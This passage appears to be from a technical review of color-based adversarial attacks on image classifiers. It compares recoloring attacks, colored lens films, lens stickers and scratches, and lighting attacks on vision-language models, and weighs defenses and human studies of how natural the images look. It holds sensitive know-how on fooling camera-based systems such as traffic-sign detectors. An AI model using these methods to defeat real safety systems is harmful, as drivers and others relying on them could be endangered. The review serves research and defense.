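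Random palettes caused about two fifths of Natural Color Fool's added errors on VGG-19, which also suggests that some of the transfer comes from changing the colors at all, rather than from the optimization. A direct test would be to apply the curves that AdvCF found for one photo to another. If they fooled AlexNet almost as often, the optimization would explain little of the transfer. cAdv needs a similar control, because its colorization network changes colors even without an attack. Bhattad and colleagues don't report how many photos a classifier gets wrong after an ordinary recoloring with 50 true-color hints.

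### JPEG compression and smoothing

A website may compress a photo before it reaches a classifier, and a defender may do the same to remove an attack. After JPEG compression at quality 75, 42.6% of cAdv's images still worked on ResNet50, compared with 11.5% and 12.7% for two small-noise attacks. After smoothing over 3-by-3 blocks of pixels, the rates were 40.8% for cAdv and 14.5% and 21.6% for the noise attacks.

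Recoloring does not always survive preprocessing better than noise attacks do. When Bhattad and colleagues tried another form of feature squeezing, reducing the photos to 32 levels per channel, 86.7% of one noise attack's images still worked, compared with 69.7% of cAdv's. Smoothing over 2-by-2 blocks cut both to about 34%.

JPEG preserves broad changes to a picture better than fine ones. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and records each block as an average plus a set of increasingly fine patterns. It rounds the fine patterns most coarsely because people hardly notice the loss. Pixel noise consists largely of these fine patterns, whereas a warm cast over a whole block mainly changes the average, which JPEG keeps.

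Median filtering replaces each pixel value with the middle value among its neighbors. This removes isolated bright and dark specks, but it cannot undo a color curve at all. A curve that never falls keeps values in the same order, so for the nine values $x_1,\dots,x_9$ in a 3-by-3 block,

$$\operatorname{median}\big(F(x_1),\dots,F(x_9)\big) = F\big(\operatorname{median}(x_1,\dots,x_9)\big)$$

Median filtering the attacked photo gives exactly the same picture as median filtering the original and then applying the curve. For example, if the median red value around a pixel is 0.5 and the curve turns 0.5 into 0.7, the result is 0.7 in either order. ACE and AdvCF can still fail after median filtering, but only because the classifier responds differently to a smoothed photo.

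Zhao and colleagues tested images that had transferred from Inception-V3 to ResNet50 against harsher JPEG compression (quality 30), median filtering, and random resizing with added borders. All four color attacks held up better than noise, and AdvCF did best overall.

Color attacks survive preprocessing less often when the attacked network is stronger. Agarla and Cavallaro found that 72.0% of ACE's images against ResNet-18 still fooled it after JPEG compression at quality 75, but only 37.4% of those against the 2022 network ConvNeXt-L did. For AdvCF, the rates were 78.8% and 43.0%. When the images were reduced to 32 colors instead, ACE's rates were 86.9% and 49.6%. A strong classifier may resist broad color changes, so the attack has to rely on the fine detail that a 64-piece curve can add. Alternatively, the images may only just fool ConvNeXt-L, so a small disturbance restores the correct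 label. Repeating the test with smooth eight-piece curves would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Preserving more of the original color

Bhattad and colleagues found that fewer of cAdv's images survive preprocessing when the hints come from more clusters.

| Clusters supplying hints | White-box success | After JPEG | After 3-by-3 smoothing | On ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 52.3% | 50.5% | 12.1% |
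| 2 | 99.9% | 46.6% | 46.5% | 17.4% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 42.6% | 40.8% | 14.1% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 38.2% | 37.7% | 6.5% |

Choosing more faithful colors barely changes white-box success, where the attacker has the model's weights, but it makes the attack less effective after the image is compressed or when it is used against another network. Transfer to ResNet152 doesn't fall steadily, though, and peaks at two clusters.

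### Grayscale conversion

Removing the color is the obvious answer to a color attack. A common formula for converting a pixel to gray is

$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$$

Suppose an attack turns a gray pixel with red, green and blue values of 0.5 into an orange one with values of 0.70, 0.43 and 0.34. The grayscale formula gives 0.209 + 0.252 + 0.039 = 0.50, so the conversion restores the original gray. Pixel noise mostly remains after the conversion because it makes some pixels lighter and others darker.

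cAdv is especially exposed, since it never changes the lightness channel. Color curves can change brightness as well as hue, and ReColorAdv does so a good deal. Zhao and colleagues found that the color attacks suffered more from grayscale conversion than noise did, and that ReColorAdv survived it best of the four.

*Natural Color Fool* reports figures that let readers separate the errors caused by an attack from those caused by the defense. The table shows VGG-19's error rate on the 1,000 photos. All the attack images were made using Inception-v3.

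| Photos | In color | After JPEG | In grayscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 11.4% | 17.4% | 26.7% |
| cAdv | 23.4% | 30.6% | 27.8% |
| ACE | 24.1% | 31.2% | 30.8% |
| ReColorAdv | 19.9% | 26.9% | 34.4% |
| Natural Color Fool | 57.7% | 62.6% | 37.9% |

On color images, cAdv adds 12.0 percentage points to the error rate and ACE adds 12.7. JPEG compression removes none of these added errors and introduces others. Grayscale conversion cuts the increase to 1.1 points for cAdv and 4.1 for ACE, but leaves ReColorAdv's almost unchanged.

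After the colors are removed, however, VGG-19 misclassifies 26.7% of unaltered photos. This is a higher error rate than cAdv or ACE caused with the colors left in, so a defender facing these transferred attacks would do better to leave the photos alone. Natural Color Fool's images cause far more errors, and removing the colors would reduce total errors if a large enough share of the incoming photos were attacks of this kind.

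How much accuracy a classifier loses without color depends on the categories it has to distinguish. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) used 16 broad categories and found that accuracy in grayscale fell by an average of only 4.8% for three networks, compared with 1.9% for people. With ImageNet's finer categories, the losses are uneven. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) found that GoogLeNet, a 2014 network, did 60% worse on fruits and 43% worse on vegetables, but only 3% worse on wheeled vehicles. A defender could therefore consider which categories matter before deciding whether to remove color.

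Training a network on grayscale pictures would reduce the accuracy lost by removing color. *The Shape of Events* (2026) compared nine models on grayscale ImageNet photos, and the most accurate had learned from a teacher network without color information. But an attacker who expects the conversion can optimize brightness instead of color, as ALA does with its lightness curve. The attack images in the grayscale tests above were not designed to withstand conversion, so the tests overstate how well it would work against an attacker who had prepared for it.

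### Networks trained to resist small noise

Adversarial training on small noise gives little protection against transferred recolorings. Bhattad and colleagues tested cAdv's images on an ordinary ResNet152 and on one trained this way. With hints from four clusters, 14.1% of the images fooled the ordinary network and 12.5% fooled the adversarially trained one. With two or eight clusters, the images fooled the adversarially trained network slightly more often than the ordinary one.

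In the results in *Natural Color Fool*, cAdv and ACE each raise error rates by similar amounts on an ordinary network and on networks trained against noise, once the errors on unaltered photos are subtracted. cAdv's images, made using Inception-v3, add 13.3 percentage points to the error rate of an ordinary ResNet-50 and between 12.8 and 13.6 points to the error rates of three large networks trained against noise. ACE's images add 8.0 points for the ResNet-50 and between 7.1 and 9.5 points for the other three.

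Adversarial training against noise may even make a network more dependent on color. In *The Shape of Events*, an adversarially trained model was about 13 points less accurate than the baseline on grayscale photos. Part of that gap may also exist on color photos, since such training usually lowers accuracy overall. Agarla and Cavallaro found that 28.2% of ACE's images from ResNet-18 fooled an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-S, against 5.6% for an ordinary ConvNeXt-L. The ConvNeXt-L is also larger, so the difference can't be attributed to training alone.

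In all these tests, the attacker optimized against a network other than the trained one. An attacker with the trained network's own weights would probably do better, so the low transfer rates don't measure how safe that network is.

### Shielding shared photos

Some of the tests use the attack to protect privacy. A company might scan photos posted online to infer where they were taken, for example in a hospital or a church. Zhao and colleagues tried AdvCF on 600 photos from 60 kinds of places that a photographer might want to keep private. It fooled four scene classifiers on 98.0% to 99.8% of the photos when it was run with access to their weights. Without that access, the rates ranged from 38.3% to 79.1%, which is higher than for objects. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because scenes have more in common with one another than objects do, which makes classifiers' predictions less confident.

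Transfer matters most here, because people who post a photo don't know which classifier will examine it. When the filters were optimized against ResNet18 and tested on ResNet50, AdvCF succeeded on 54.0% of photos and ACE on 22.4%. Even AdvCF would leave nearly half the photos readable to the classifier, and the owner couldn't tell which. The resistance to JPEG compression is an advantage for this use, since websites commonly recompress uploads. But a company can keep a photo and run a better classifier on it years later, when the owner can no longer change the filter on that copy.

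The second protective use is for attractive photos that others might want to use in advertising. A website is less likely to promote a photo if a program that rates photo quality gives it a low score. Zhao and colleagues attacked one such program, NIMA, using 1,000 photos that people had rated above 5 out of 10. Small noise pushed every score below 5, even when it changed each pixel value by at most one level out of 255. AdvCF did this for only 25.6% of the photos when guided toward the Nashville filter and 39.3% when guided toward Toaster.

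Zhao and colleagues infer that NIMA has learned to rate broad color changes sensibly. But the guided attack also has to stay close to the filter's style, a constraint the noise attack doesn't have. On their own, the two Instagram filters pushed fewer than 2% of the photos below NIMA's threshold, which Zhao and colleagues cite as confirmation that the filters don't spoil the pictures. This is weak confirmation because it relies on scores from the model under attack.

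AdvCF also works on segmentation networks, which are usually scored by how well their predicted regions overlap with the correct ones. With white-box access, AdvCF cut this score to between 27.6% and 44.8% of its original value on two designs, DeepLab-v3 and PSPNet. Images made for one network cut another's score to between 44.2% and 76.6% of its original value. PSPNet was more accurate than DeepLab-v3 on unaltered photos but lost more under attack. The altered photos made the networks miss objects, detect objects in the background that weren't there, or mislabel objects they had outlined correctly.

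### Transformers and newer convolutional networks

Newer classifiers are still vulnerable to an attacker who has their weights, as Sahay's 2021 results on vision transformers suggested. Agarla and Cavallaro later tested ACE and AdvCF on ConvNeXt-L and on DeiT-B, a vision transformer. The last two columns of the table show how well images made against ResNet-18 transferred.

| Classifier | ACE, white-box | AdvCF, white-box | ACE from ResNet-18 | AdvCF from ResNet-18 |
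|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 96.6% | 92.9% | 31.6% | 34.9% |
| DeiT-B | 98.1% | 84.6% | 13.0% | 15.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.2% | 75.8% | 5.6% | 7.2% |

AdvCF is less successful against the stronger networks, probably because it has hard limits and ACE doesn't. Both attacks also transfer less well to stronger networks. Images that fool an old network rarely fool ConvNeXt-L, which labels 96.4% of the unaltered photos correctly. Images made against ConvNeXt-L transfer better to old networks, and 49.1% of those made by ACE also fool ResNet-18.

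cAdv seems to transfer to transformers better than ACE does. In *Natural Color Fool*, its images from ResNet-18 raised the error rate of DeiT-S, a smaller relative of DeiT-B, from 5.8% to 30.4%. ACE's raised it only to 9.1%. On two other transformers, cAdv added 21 and 31 points and ACE added about 8 or 9. The patches of color that cAdv leaves may disturb transformers more than an even cast does, though the two attacks also differ in strength at their default settings.

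### Vision-language models

Most published results for cAdv, ACE and AdvCF are for networks designed between 2012 and 2017, so they do not show how current models fare. There appear to be no published tests of the three attacks on CLIP, which matches images with text, or on current models that answer questions about images. In 2025, Xue and colleagues believed they were the first to study whether attacks transfer to large vision-language models, and their attack uses an image generator rather than a color filter.

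The nearest evidence comes from attacks that change the lighting in a photo. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) searched for artificial lighting that would make such models answer questions wrongly. The score of LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, fell from 68 to 48. Random lighting alone lowered it to 59, so nearly half of the loss needed no optimization. BLIP-2's score fell from 54 to 51 under random lighting and to 33 under optimized lighting.

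*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) describes an attack that shines a triangle of light on part of the scene. The attack cut LLaVA-1.5's score to 24 and InstructBLIP's from 68 to 15. These effects are large, but a bright triangle can cover an object or distract from it, which a color curve cannot do. Both models are also several years old.

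Anyone who repeats the color experiments on a vision-language model will have to ask questions whose answers don't change when the image is recolored, such as what an object is or how many there are. If an attack turns a red umbrella green, "green" becomes the right answer to a question about its color, so that answer doesn't show that the attack has fooled the model.

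## Physical tests with colored film over a camera lens

Hu and Shi's color-film attack changes what the camera records, while most of the attacks described so far edit a picture after the camera has taken it. The attacker puts a translucent colored sheet in front of the lens and doesn't touch the objects in the scene.

### One color and one intensity

Four numbers describe a film. Three give its color $c$ as amounts of red, green and blue from 0 to 255, and the fourth is its intensity $I$, where a higher value means a less transparent film. The paper leaves the blending rule unstated, apart from naming a function that "simply synthesizes" photo and film. The most likely rule is a weighted average,

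$$x' = (1-I)\,x + I\,c$$

where $x$ is a pixel's original color. Two pieces of evidence support this. Tiliwalidi, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Camera Patch*, a later paper that Hu coauthored, describe the blending step of a similar attack as a simple linear fusion. The other evidence comes from black film. Hu and Shi (2022), in *Impact of Colour Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a companion paper, write that they add the film's color values to the photo. Pure addition of black would change nothing, yet black film lowered ResNet50's accuracy from 85.83% to 82.65%. The program must therefore also dim the original photo, as the average does.

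A magenta film (255, 0, 255) at intensity 0.4 turns an orange pixel (200, 120, 40) pink. The new red value is 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 255 = 222, green is 0.6 × 120 = 72, and blue is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 255 = 126. Two pixels whose red values differed by 100 now differ by 60. Black turns dark purple because red and blue can no longer fall below 102. Strong films look like haze because haze also lightens the dark parts of a scene and reduces contrast everywhere.

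A clear colored filter only removes light, so black stays black. The formula instead fits a slightly milky film that scatters light into the dark areas, and the amount of scattered light would depend on the sun and nearby lamps.

### Searching a 26-bit code

Each color value takes eight bits, and two more bits select one of four intensities, for example from 0.3 to 0.6. That makes 26 bits, or about 67 million possible films. The attack searches them with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate codes and recombines them:

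1. Start with random codes, 100 of them in the paper's test of the search.
2. Blend each film with the photo and ask the classifier for its label and its confidence in the correct label.
3. Stop if any film changes the label.
4. Otherwise, discard the tenth of the codes that left the classifier most confident, and replace them with new random codes.
5. Swap parts between codes with a probability of 0.7, flip bits with a probability of 0.1, and return to step 2.

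With 100 rounds, the search could need 10,000 queries per photo, but in the example that Hu and Shi plot, the confidence settled within a few rounds. The binary code is awkward for colors because changing a green value from 127 (01111111) to 128 (10000000), a difference nobody could see, requires flipping all eight bits. This probably matters little with only four numbers to find. Hu and Shi don't compare the search with trying random films.

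### Success on digital images

Hu and Shi first simulated films on 1,000 ImageNet photos that ResNet50 had labeled correctly. The attack changed the label of 95.9% of them according to the May 2023 revision of the paper, and 82.1% according to an earlier version. Hu and Shi also measured the success rate at different intensities.

| Intensity | Contrast left in the photo | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
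| 0.1 | 90% | 15.8% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 27.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 38.9% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 54.6% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 69.2% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 82.1% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 92.4% |

The contrast column follows from the blending rule above. The earlier version's overall rate equals the rate at intensity 0.6. The revised version's overall rate is higher than the rate at 0.7, so the search probably used films with intensities above 0.7, although the paper's example range ends at 0.6.

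All these rates allow a different film for each photo, but someone who tampers with a car's camera has to choose one film for everything the car will pass. A dataset that Hu and Shi built for another purpose better shows what a single film can do. They took 50 photos from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and applied 27 films to each photo, one for every combination of 0, 127 and 255 in the three color channels, which made 1.35 million images. All the films had an intensity of 0.4. Magenta did the most damage, cutting ResNet50's accuracy from 85.83% to 49.27%, so at least 43% of the photos that the network had labeled correctly must have changed label. At the same intensity, searching for a film for each photo succeeded on 54.6% of the 1,000 test photos, so the search seems to add only about 12 percentage points to the effect of a single magenta film.

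At this intensity, the color itself causes most of the loss in accuracy. In the companion paper, Hu and Shi report that a medium gray film, which reduces contrast just as much, lowered ResNet50's accuracy by only about 4 points. A second table in that paper gives lower accuracies for the same network and films, without explanation, but the gap between gray and magenta is 32 or 33 points in both tables. The effect also varies greatly between networks. Green film cut AlexNet's accuracy from 71.59% to 11.60%, while GoogLeNet, which started at 75.87%, never fell below 63.95% under any film.

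Hu and Shi attribute some of the errors to the colors in the training photos. Under a blue film, ResNet50 classified a mud turtle as a jellyfish, and most jellyfish photos in ImageNet have blue backgrounds. The companion paper similarly supposes that green has a strong effect because the training set contains too many green pictures. That doesn't explain why magenta, which is rare in photos, caused ResNet50 to make more errors than green did. The network may simply be less accurate on images with unfamiliar colors.

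### Printed films and a phone camera

Hu and Shi printed the films and photographed objects through them with an iPhone 6s. The printer weakened the colors, so they adjusted the printed color and intensity to compensate. Indoors, with objects such as a cleaver, a plastic bag and a street sign, the films fooled ResNet50 on 80.8% of 26 photos. Outdoors, with a black swan, a trash can and a street sign, they fooled it on 86.7% of 105 photos.

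These rates correspond to 21 and 91 successes. The 95% confidence intervals would be about 62% to 91% indoors and 79% to 92% outdoors if the photos were independent. The true uncertainty is larger because the photos show the same few objects. In another test, on a stop sign, the attack succeeded on 85.2% of photos taken head-on, 77.8% at 30 degrees and 85.2% at 45 degrees. These percentages would fit 27 photos per angle, which would make the drop at 30 degrees a difference of two photos.

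The tests show that a printed sheet can produce the errors the simulation predicts, at least for some objects. They don't show how often this would happen on a road or whether the optimized color mattered. Testing the effect of the color would require photos of the same objects through a gray film and through films of random colors.

The transfer results are another reason for caution. Of the simulated images that fooled ResNet50, 26.1% also fooled Inception-v3, 36.0% fooled DenseNet and 28.6% fooled GoogLeNet. Of the physical photos that fooled ResNet50, between 80% and 100% fooled each of these networks, depending on the angle. Hu and Shi take this as a sign of how dangerous the attack is. But it would be odd for a printed copy of a digital attack to transfer so much better than the original. The printed films may have degraded the pictures more than the simulated ones, or the other networks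 may have had trouble with these objects even without a film. The samples may also have been small, since the percentages are consistent with only 13 to 15 photos.

No one asked viewers about the pictures, either. Hu and Shi concede that their images may look more conspicuous than those of two earlier attacks, which put stickers or a laser beam on the object. They reply that the film's color can be adapted to the surroundings, but their search doesn't do this, because it selects only for a drop in the classifier's confidence. A magenta tint wouldn't pass for mist, as a pale gray one might. The strongest films also leave less than a third of the contrast, and if people hesitate to identify the object through them too, the classifier's mistake is less remarkable.

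### Retraining on 27 fixed films

Hu and Shi also continued training ResNet50 on the 1.35 million images as a defense. They report that the new network labels more than 95% of the filmed images correctly. The earlier version of the paper says more than 99%.

They describe this as adversarial training, but they don't attack the network while training it. They use the same 27 films throughout, all at one intensity, so the network is never trained on a film chosen because it still causes mistakes.

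The 95% accuracy may not even measure how well the retrained network handles these 27 films on new photos. The paper describes no separate set of test photos, and the original network's accuracy on the unaltered photos was only 85.83%. If the network had only learned to ignore the films, its accuracy on filmed photos should be about the same. The much higher score suggests that it learned the particular photos, each of which could have appeared 27 times in training.

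The starting accuracy of 85.83% is suspiciously high. ResNet50 usually labels about 76% of ImageNet's validation photos correctly. The companion paper by Hu and Shi gives similarly high starting figures for other networks, such as 71.59% for AlexNet, which usually gets about 57%. The photos probably came from ImageNet's training set, which was used to train these networks. One garbled sentence in the companion paper mentions the validation set, but that set contains exactly 50 photos per category, so there would have been no need to select 50 at random.

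*Adversarial Color Projection* (2022), from the same lead authors, projects colored light and tries the same defense with 27 fixed colors. The retrained network labeled more than 90% of that set correctly. The paper also repeated the search for colors that fooled the retrained network, a check missing from the film study. The attack still succeeded 78.2% of the time, compared with 97.6% before retraining. High accuracy on a fixed grid of colors is therefore weak evidence of robustness to the colors in between, and the same is probably true of the film defense.

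Some networks lose less accuracy on tinted photos even though they were not trained on these films. In the companion paper, Hu and Shi found this for ResNet50 after training with AugMix, which mixes several ordinary distortions of each photo. They did not run the film search against that network.

### Dots, strips and scratches

Colored film is one of the simpler things an attacker can put on a lens. *Adversarial camera stickers* (Li, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) describes a mostly transparent sticker with small colored spots, designed to make a classifier give a chosen wrong label to every view of a certain kind of object. The classifier gave that label 49.6% of the time. This rate is lower than the film's, but the sticker's task is much harder because the film only has to cause some mistake, not a particular one. *The Translucent Patch* (2020) extended the idea to object detectors, which locate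 objects in a picture as well as naming them. Its patch has eight shapes printed on transparent paper and is meant to hide one class of object while the detector still finds the others.

Tiliwalidi and colleagues reduced the patch to one translucent strip that crosses the picture from edge to edge. They chose its position, width, color and opacity with a search that uses only the detector's outputs. They then filmed traffic signs through the strip and counted how often a detector they had trained on Chinese signs missed or mislabeled them. Indoors, the strip succeeded on 78.2% of 1,630 video frames with two identical signs and on 96.3% of 4,772 frames with two different ones. The paper reports the success rate on 2,624 outdoor frames inconsistently, as both 83.31% and 88.31%. These tests used far more images than the film tests, but neighboring video frames are nearly identical, so there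 were far fewer independent trials than frames.

The strip's color made little difference in a digital test of 27 colors, although magenta film did far more harm than gray film. This may be because a strip of any color adds two long edges to the picture, while a film adds none. The sign detector also seems to have been fragile. In simulation, a strip covering nine tenths of the picture at half opacity, which is almost a film, defeated it on every sign. A strip of the same width and opacity succeeded only 50.8% and 55.9% of the time against two detectors for everyday objects.

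A tinted sheet or strip affects every frame and looks suspicious to anyone who finds it on the lens. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes lens stickers that imitate raindrops. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) scratch the lens or its cover instead. The scratch has almost no effect until a bright light, such as a headlight, hits it and produces a streak across the picture. They used it to mislead programs that estimate distance from a single camera. In the strongest physical case, the program's estimate of the distance to a car rose from about 20 meters to about 26 meters.

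The experiment with scratched camera covers includes controls that the film tests lack, though it isn't a color attack. He and colleagues recorded the scene with two cameras at once, one behind a scratched cover and the other behind a clean one. They repeated this with clean covers on both cameras to measure how much the cameras differed. At night they also left the scratched cover on and switched off the car's lights, and the average distance estimate changed by less than 2%. In simulation, random scratches had less effect than optimized ones in every condition. The optimized scratches kept between 24% and 92% of their effect on scenes and cars that the search had not used.

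They tried adversarial training as a defense too. It did not stop an attacker who optimized a new scratch against the retrained model.

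## Human studies of how natural the images look

The cAdv and AdvCF teams both asked people about their images, using workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. cAdv's images did well in both studies, but they did very badly a few years later, when Fazlija's group showed people single images and asked whether they had been modified. Hu and Shi did not ask viewers about their filmed photos.

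### Picking the real photo

Bhattad and colleagues tested 200 altered images per attack, using the same 200 photos for each. A worker saw an altered image and a real photo for three seconds, then had up to five minutes to choose the realistic one. At least ten workers judged each pair, and 598 workers took part. An attack's score is the share of times workers chose its image over the real photo, so 0.5 means they couldn't tell the difference.

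| Attack | Largest change to a channel value (average, on a scale from 0 to 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner noise | 0.054 | 0.506 |
| Iterative noise, faint | 0.051 | 0.497 |
| Iterative noise, strong | 0.21 | 0.355 |
| Iterative noise, strongest | 0.347 | 0.332 |
| cAdv, hints from 1 cluster | not given | 0.427 |
| cAdv, hints from 2 clusters | 0.489 | 0.437 |
| cAdv, hints from 4 clusters | 0.448 | 0.473 |
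| cAdv, hints from 8 clusters | 0.425 | 0.476 |

The paper gives cAdv's average as 0.476, but that is the score of its best version. The four versions average 0.453. For tAdv, the texture attack, the paper also reports the best score, 0.433, as the average.

The scores are easier to interpret as detection rates. If workers recognize the altered image in a share $d$ of trials and guess in the rest, the score is $(1-d)/2$. A score of 0.473 then means that workers recognized the altered image in about 5% of trials. For the version with hints from one cluster, the rate is about 15%.

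If all the workers had clicked at random, the images with strong noise would also have scored 0.5. Their low scores therefore show that many workers were looking, and that they tolerated large color changes much better than large amounts of noise. But even the strongest noise, which changed some values by about 88 of 255 brightness steps, passed as the realistic image a third of the time. Three seconds may be too short, or many workers may not have been paying attention. Either would push every score toward 0.5 and make cAdv look better than it is.

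### Which photos the workers compared

Bhattad and colleagues describe each pair as an altered image and a "benign" one, but the benign image was apparently not always the photo that the altered one was made from. They count 600 unique pairs for each attack, but 200 altered images have only 200 originals. Unless the count includes something else, at least 400 pairs must have shown a real photo of a different scene.

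The scores by category are consistent with this. Faint noise is almost invisible, so an image with it should score about 0.5 against its own original, whatever the photo shows. But the faint iterative noise scored 0.75 on photos of mergansers, a kind of duck, and 0.27 on photos of photocopiers, so workers apparently found the duck photos more realistic.

If so, the study is closer than it first seems to the situation color attacks are designed for, in which the viewer doesn't have the original. But it would also mean that workers often chose an image for its subject. Because each attack's images were paired with a mix of more and less appealing images, such choices average out to about 0.5 and hide some of the effect of the recoloring.

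What the photos show matters less when comparing attacks, because every attack used the same 200 photos. cAdv with hints from four clusters scored lower than the Carlini-Wagner noise in eight of the ten categories, and 3.2 percentage points lower on average. Treating the ten categories as a sample gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 6.1 points. This version of cAdv also scored 2.3 points lower on average than the faint iterative noise, but that gap could be due to chance. cAdv's better versions were therefore at most slightly less convincing than faint noise, though this may hold only for hurried viewers.

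### Choosing a picture to share

Zhao and colleagues asked workers to imagine sharing a photo on a site such as Facebook. Each worker saw the original and two altered versions, each made by a different attack, and chose the version that was more acceptable to share. The test used 222 photos and four color attacks, which the researchers had tuned to transfer about equally well to other classifiers.

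They also included control cases, in which the two altered versions were identical, to find careless workers. For each photo they kept the judgments of the ten workers who did best on these controls, which left 262 of the 346 workers. The table shows how often workers chose the row's attack over the column's.

| | cAdv | ReColorAdv | AdvCF | ColorFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cAdv | – | 55.7% | 68.0% | 74.0% |
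| ReColorAdv | 44.3% | – | 67.1% | 69.7% |
| AdvCF | 32.0% | 32.9% | – | 60.1% |
| ColorFool | 26.0% | 30.3% | 39.9% | – |

The six comparisons fit a single ranking, with cAdv first and ColorFool last. AdvCF, the researchers' own attack, beat only ColorFool.

This result counted against the color curve. Zhao and colleagues had claimed in the earlier ACE paper that it gave better image quality than both cAdv and ReColorAdv, but they left a user study for later. They relied on example pictures and on the largest change to any pixel value, which was about 46 brightness steps for ACE, 97 for ReColorAdv and 116 for cAdv. The largest change is a poor measure of quality because one small stain can determine it. ACE changed its photos about twice as much as cAdv did when measured by $L_2$ distance, which counts changes across the whole picture.

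The user study doesn't quite refute the claim about ACE, because it tested the redesigned attack, AdvCF, and ACE itself might have done better. However, cAdv won despite running in a less realistic setting. Zhao and colleagues gave it hints from two clusters to equalize transfer, a setting that scored 0.437 in cAdv's own study. The ACE paper had used the more realistic setting with eight clusters.

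### Stains, color casts and faded pictures

Zhao and colleagues examined the images to explain the workers' preferences. cAdv changes colors locally, so most of the photo keeps believable colors even if one part looks stained. AdvCF changes colors throughout the image. Workers preferred it when the new colors suited the scene, and preferred cAdv when AdvCF gave something an unnatural color. ReColorAdv was tuned to change brightness more than color, because people are less sensitive to brightness, and its results resemble faded photos. ColorFool gave unrealistic colors to objects outside its four protected categories and left visible errors at the edges of regions.

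These explanations are plausible, but the workers didn't give them. The layout of the test may also have contributed. The original appeared directly above, which makes a yellow cast over the whole picture obvious, while a stain in one corner leaves the rest matching. Without the original, a viewer might take the cast for evening light or a filter but couldn't explain the stain that way, which could reverse the ranking of cAdv and AdvCF.

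Showing workers the original makes sense if the method is meant for people who recolor their own photos to protect their privacy, since they have the original and want a version they would be happy to post. The study fits this use fairly well, though its workers judged strangers' photos. It is much less suited to testing whether a picture arouses suspicion in someone who comes across it online.

Workers also had to pick one of two pictures even if both looked terrible, so 68% for cAdv doesn't mean that people found its pictures acceptable. A third option, such as posting neither, would have shown how often they did.

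Zhao and colleagues selected the 222 photos from an initial 1,000, keeping those on which all four attacks had fooled at least one classifier they weren't optimized against. This let them compare the attacks on the same photos, but classifiers are easy to fool on these photos, so the study can't show how the attacks would rank on the other 778.

### How precise the scores are

Both studies collected thousands of judgments, so the error from sampling seems tiny at first. For a share $p$ measured from $n$ judgments, the 95% margin of error is roughly

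$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big(1+(m-1)\rho\big)}$$

where $m$ is the number of judgments per photo and $\rho$ (rho) measures how much judgments of the same photo resemble each other. If $\rho=0$, they are no more alike than judgments of different photos. If $\rho=1$, everyone who sees a photo gives the same answer, and extra viewers add no information.

The true value behind the cAdv score of 0.473 is probably below 0.5, though not by much. Each cAdv score rests on at least 6,000 judgments, which would give this one a margin of error of 1.3 points if judgments of the same photo were uncorrelated ($\rho=0$). But some photos convince nearly everyone and others hardly anyone, and the differences between categories alone imply a $\rho$ of about 0.05. With 30 judgments per photo, this widens the margin to 2.0 points, and differences between photos in the same category would widen it further.

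Bhattad and colleagues call the drop from 0.476 with eight clusters to 0.437 with two "not significant", but report no test. The drop is more than four standard errors if the judgments are independent, and 2.7 if $\rho$ is 0.05. Keeping fewer of the original colors probably makes the pictures less convincing.

In the AdvCF study, each comparison has 2,220 judgments, ten for each of 222 photos. If the judgments are independent, the margin of error is about 2 points. In the worst case, judgments of the same photo are perfectly correlated ($\rho=1$), which leaves the equivalent of 222 judgments and a margin of about 6 points. Even then, AdvCF's losses to cAdv and ReColorAdv are far too large to be due to chance, and its win over ColorFool is unlikely to be. cAdv's lead over ReColorAdv, 55.7% to 44.3%, might be due to chance.

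Repeated answers from the same worker have a similar effect. Someone who likes strong colors will tend to choose the more colorful picture every time, so ten answers from that person carry less information than one answer each from ten people. The 262 workers averaged about eight answers each per comparison. In cAdv's study, workers averaged about ten answers per attack and could return for up to five rounds. How much this widens the margins depends on how consistent each person's tastes are. A mixed-effects model would have been the right analysis for both studies because it estimates the variation between workers and between photos separately, which handles both problems.

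### Single photos without the original

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija and colleagues used this kind of model but showed participants no comparison picture. They ran a separate experiment for each attack, with 50 to 74 participants who had passed tests of color vision and of their understanding of the task. Each participant rated 50 real photos and 50 altered ones, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six more images served as attention checks. Each participant saw a random selection of photos, so they rarely saw both versions of the same one.

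| Attack | Photos on which it fooled the classifier | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random hue and saturation shifts | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

Fazlija and colleagues counted an attack as natural only if its average score was within 0.2 of the average for real photos. They checked this with an equivalence test, which assumes that the two averages differ by more than 0.2 unless the data rule that out. An ordinary test assumes no difference, so an attack could pass simply because the study had too few participants to detect one.

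All three color attacks failed. Their gaps were at least ten times the tolerance of 0.2, so its exact value hardly matters. The tolerance came from how much the average for real photos varied between random groups of 50 participants. It isn't a measured threshold at which people become suspicious.

The random shifts did best, although they are by far the simplest of the three attacks and Bhattad's group had called their results unrealistic. This fits the idea that people accept a uniform color cast more easily than patches when they can't see the original. But participants saw only successful attacks, and the random shifts succeeded on just 14.2% of the photos. Those photos may have needed only a mild change, while participants judged Natural Color Fool on nearly all the photos.

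Three diffusion-based attacks, which use image generators and can change more than color, also failed. The most convincing had an average rating of −0.52, but it fooled the classifier on only 8.1% of photos. Real photos also scored lower in that experiment, at 0.59 instead of about 0.9. People apparently doubt real photos more when the fakes among them are good, so ratings from different experiments aren't directly comparable.

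### Two very different results for cAdv

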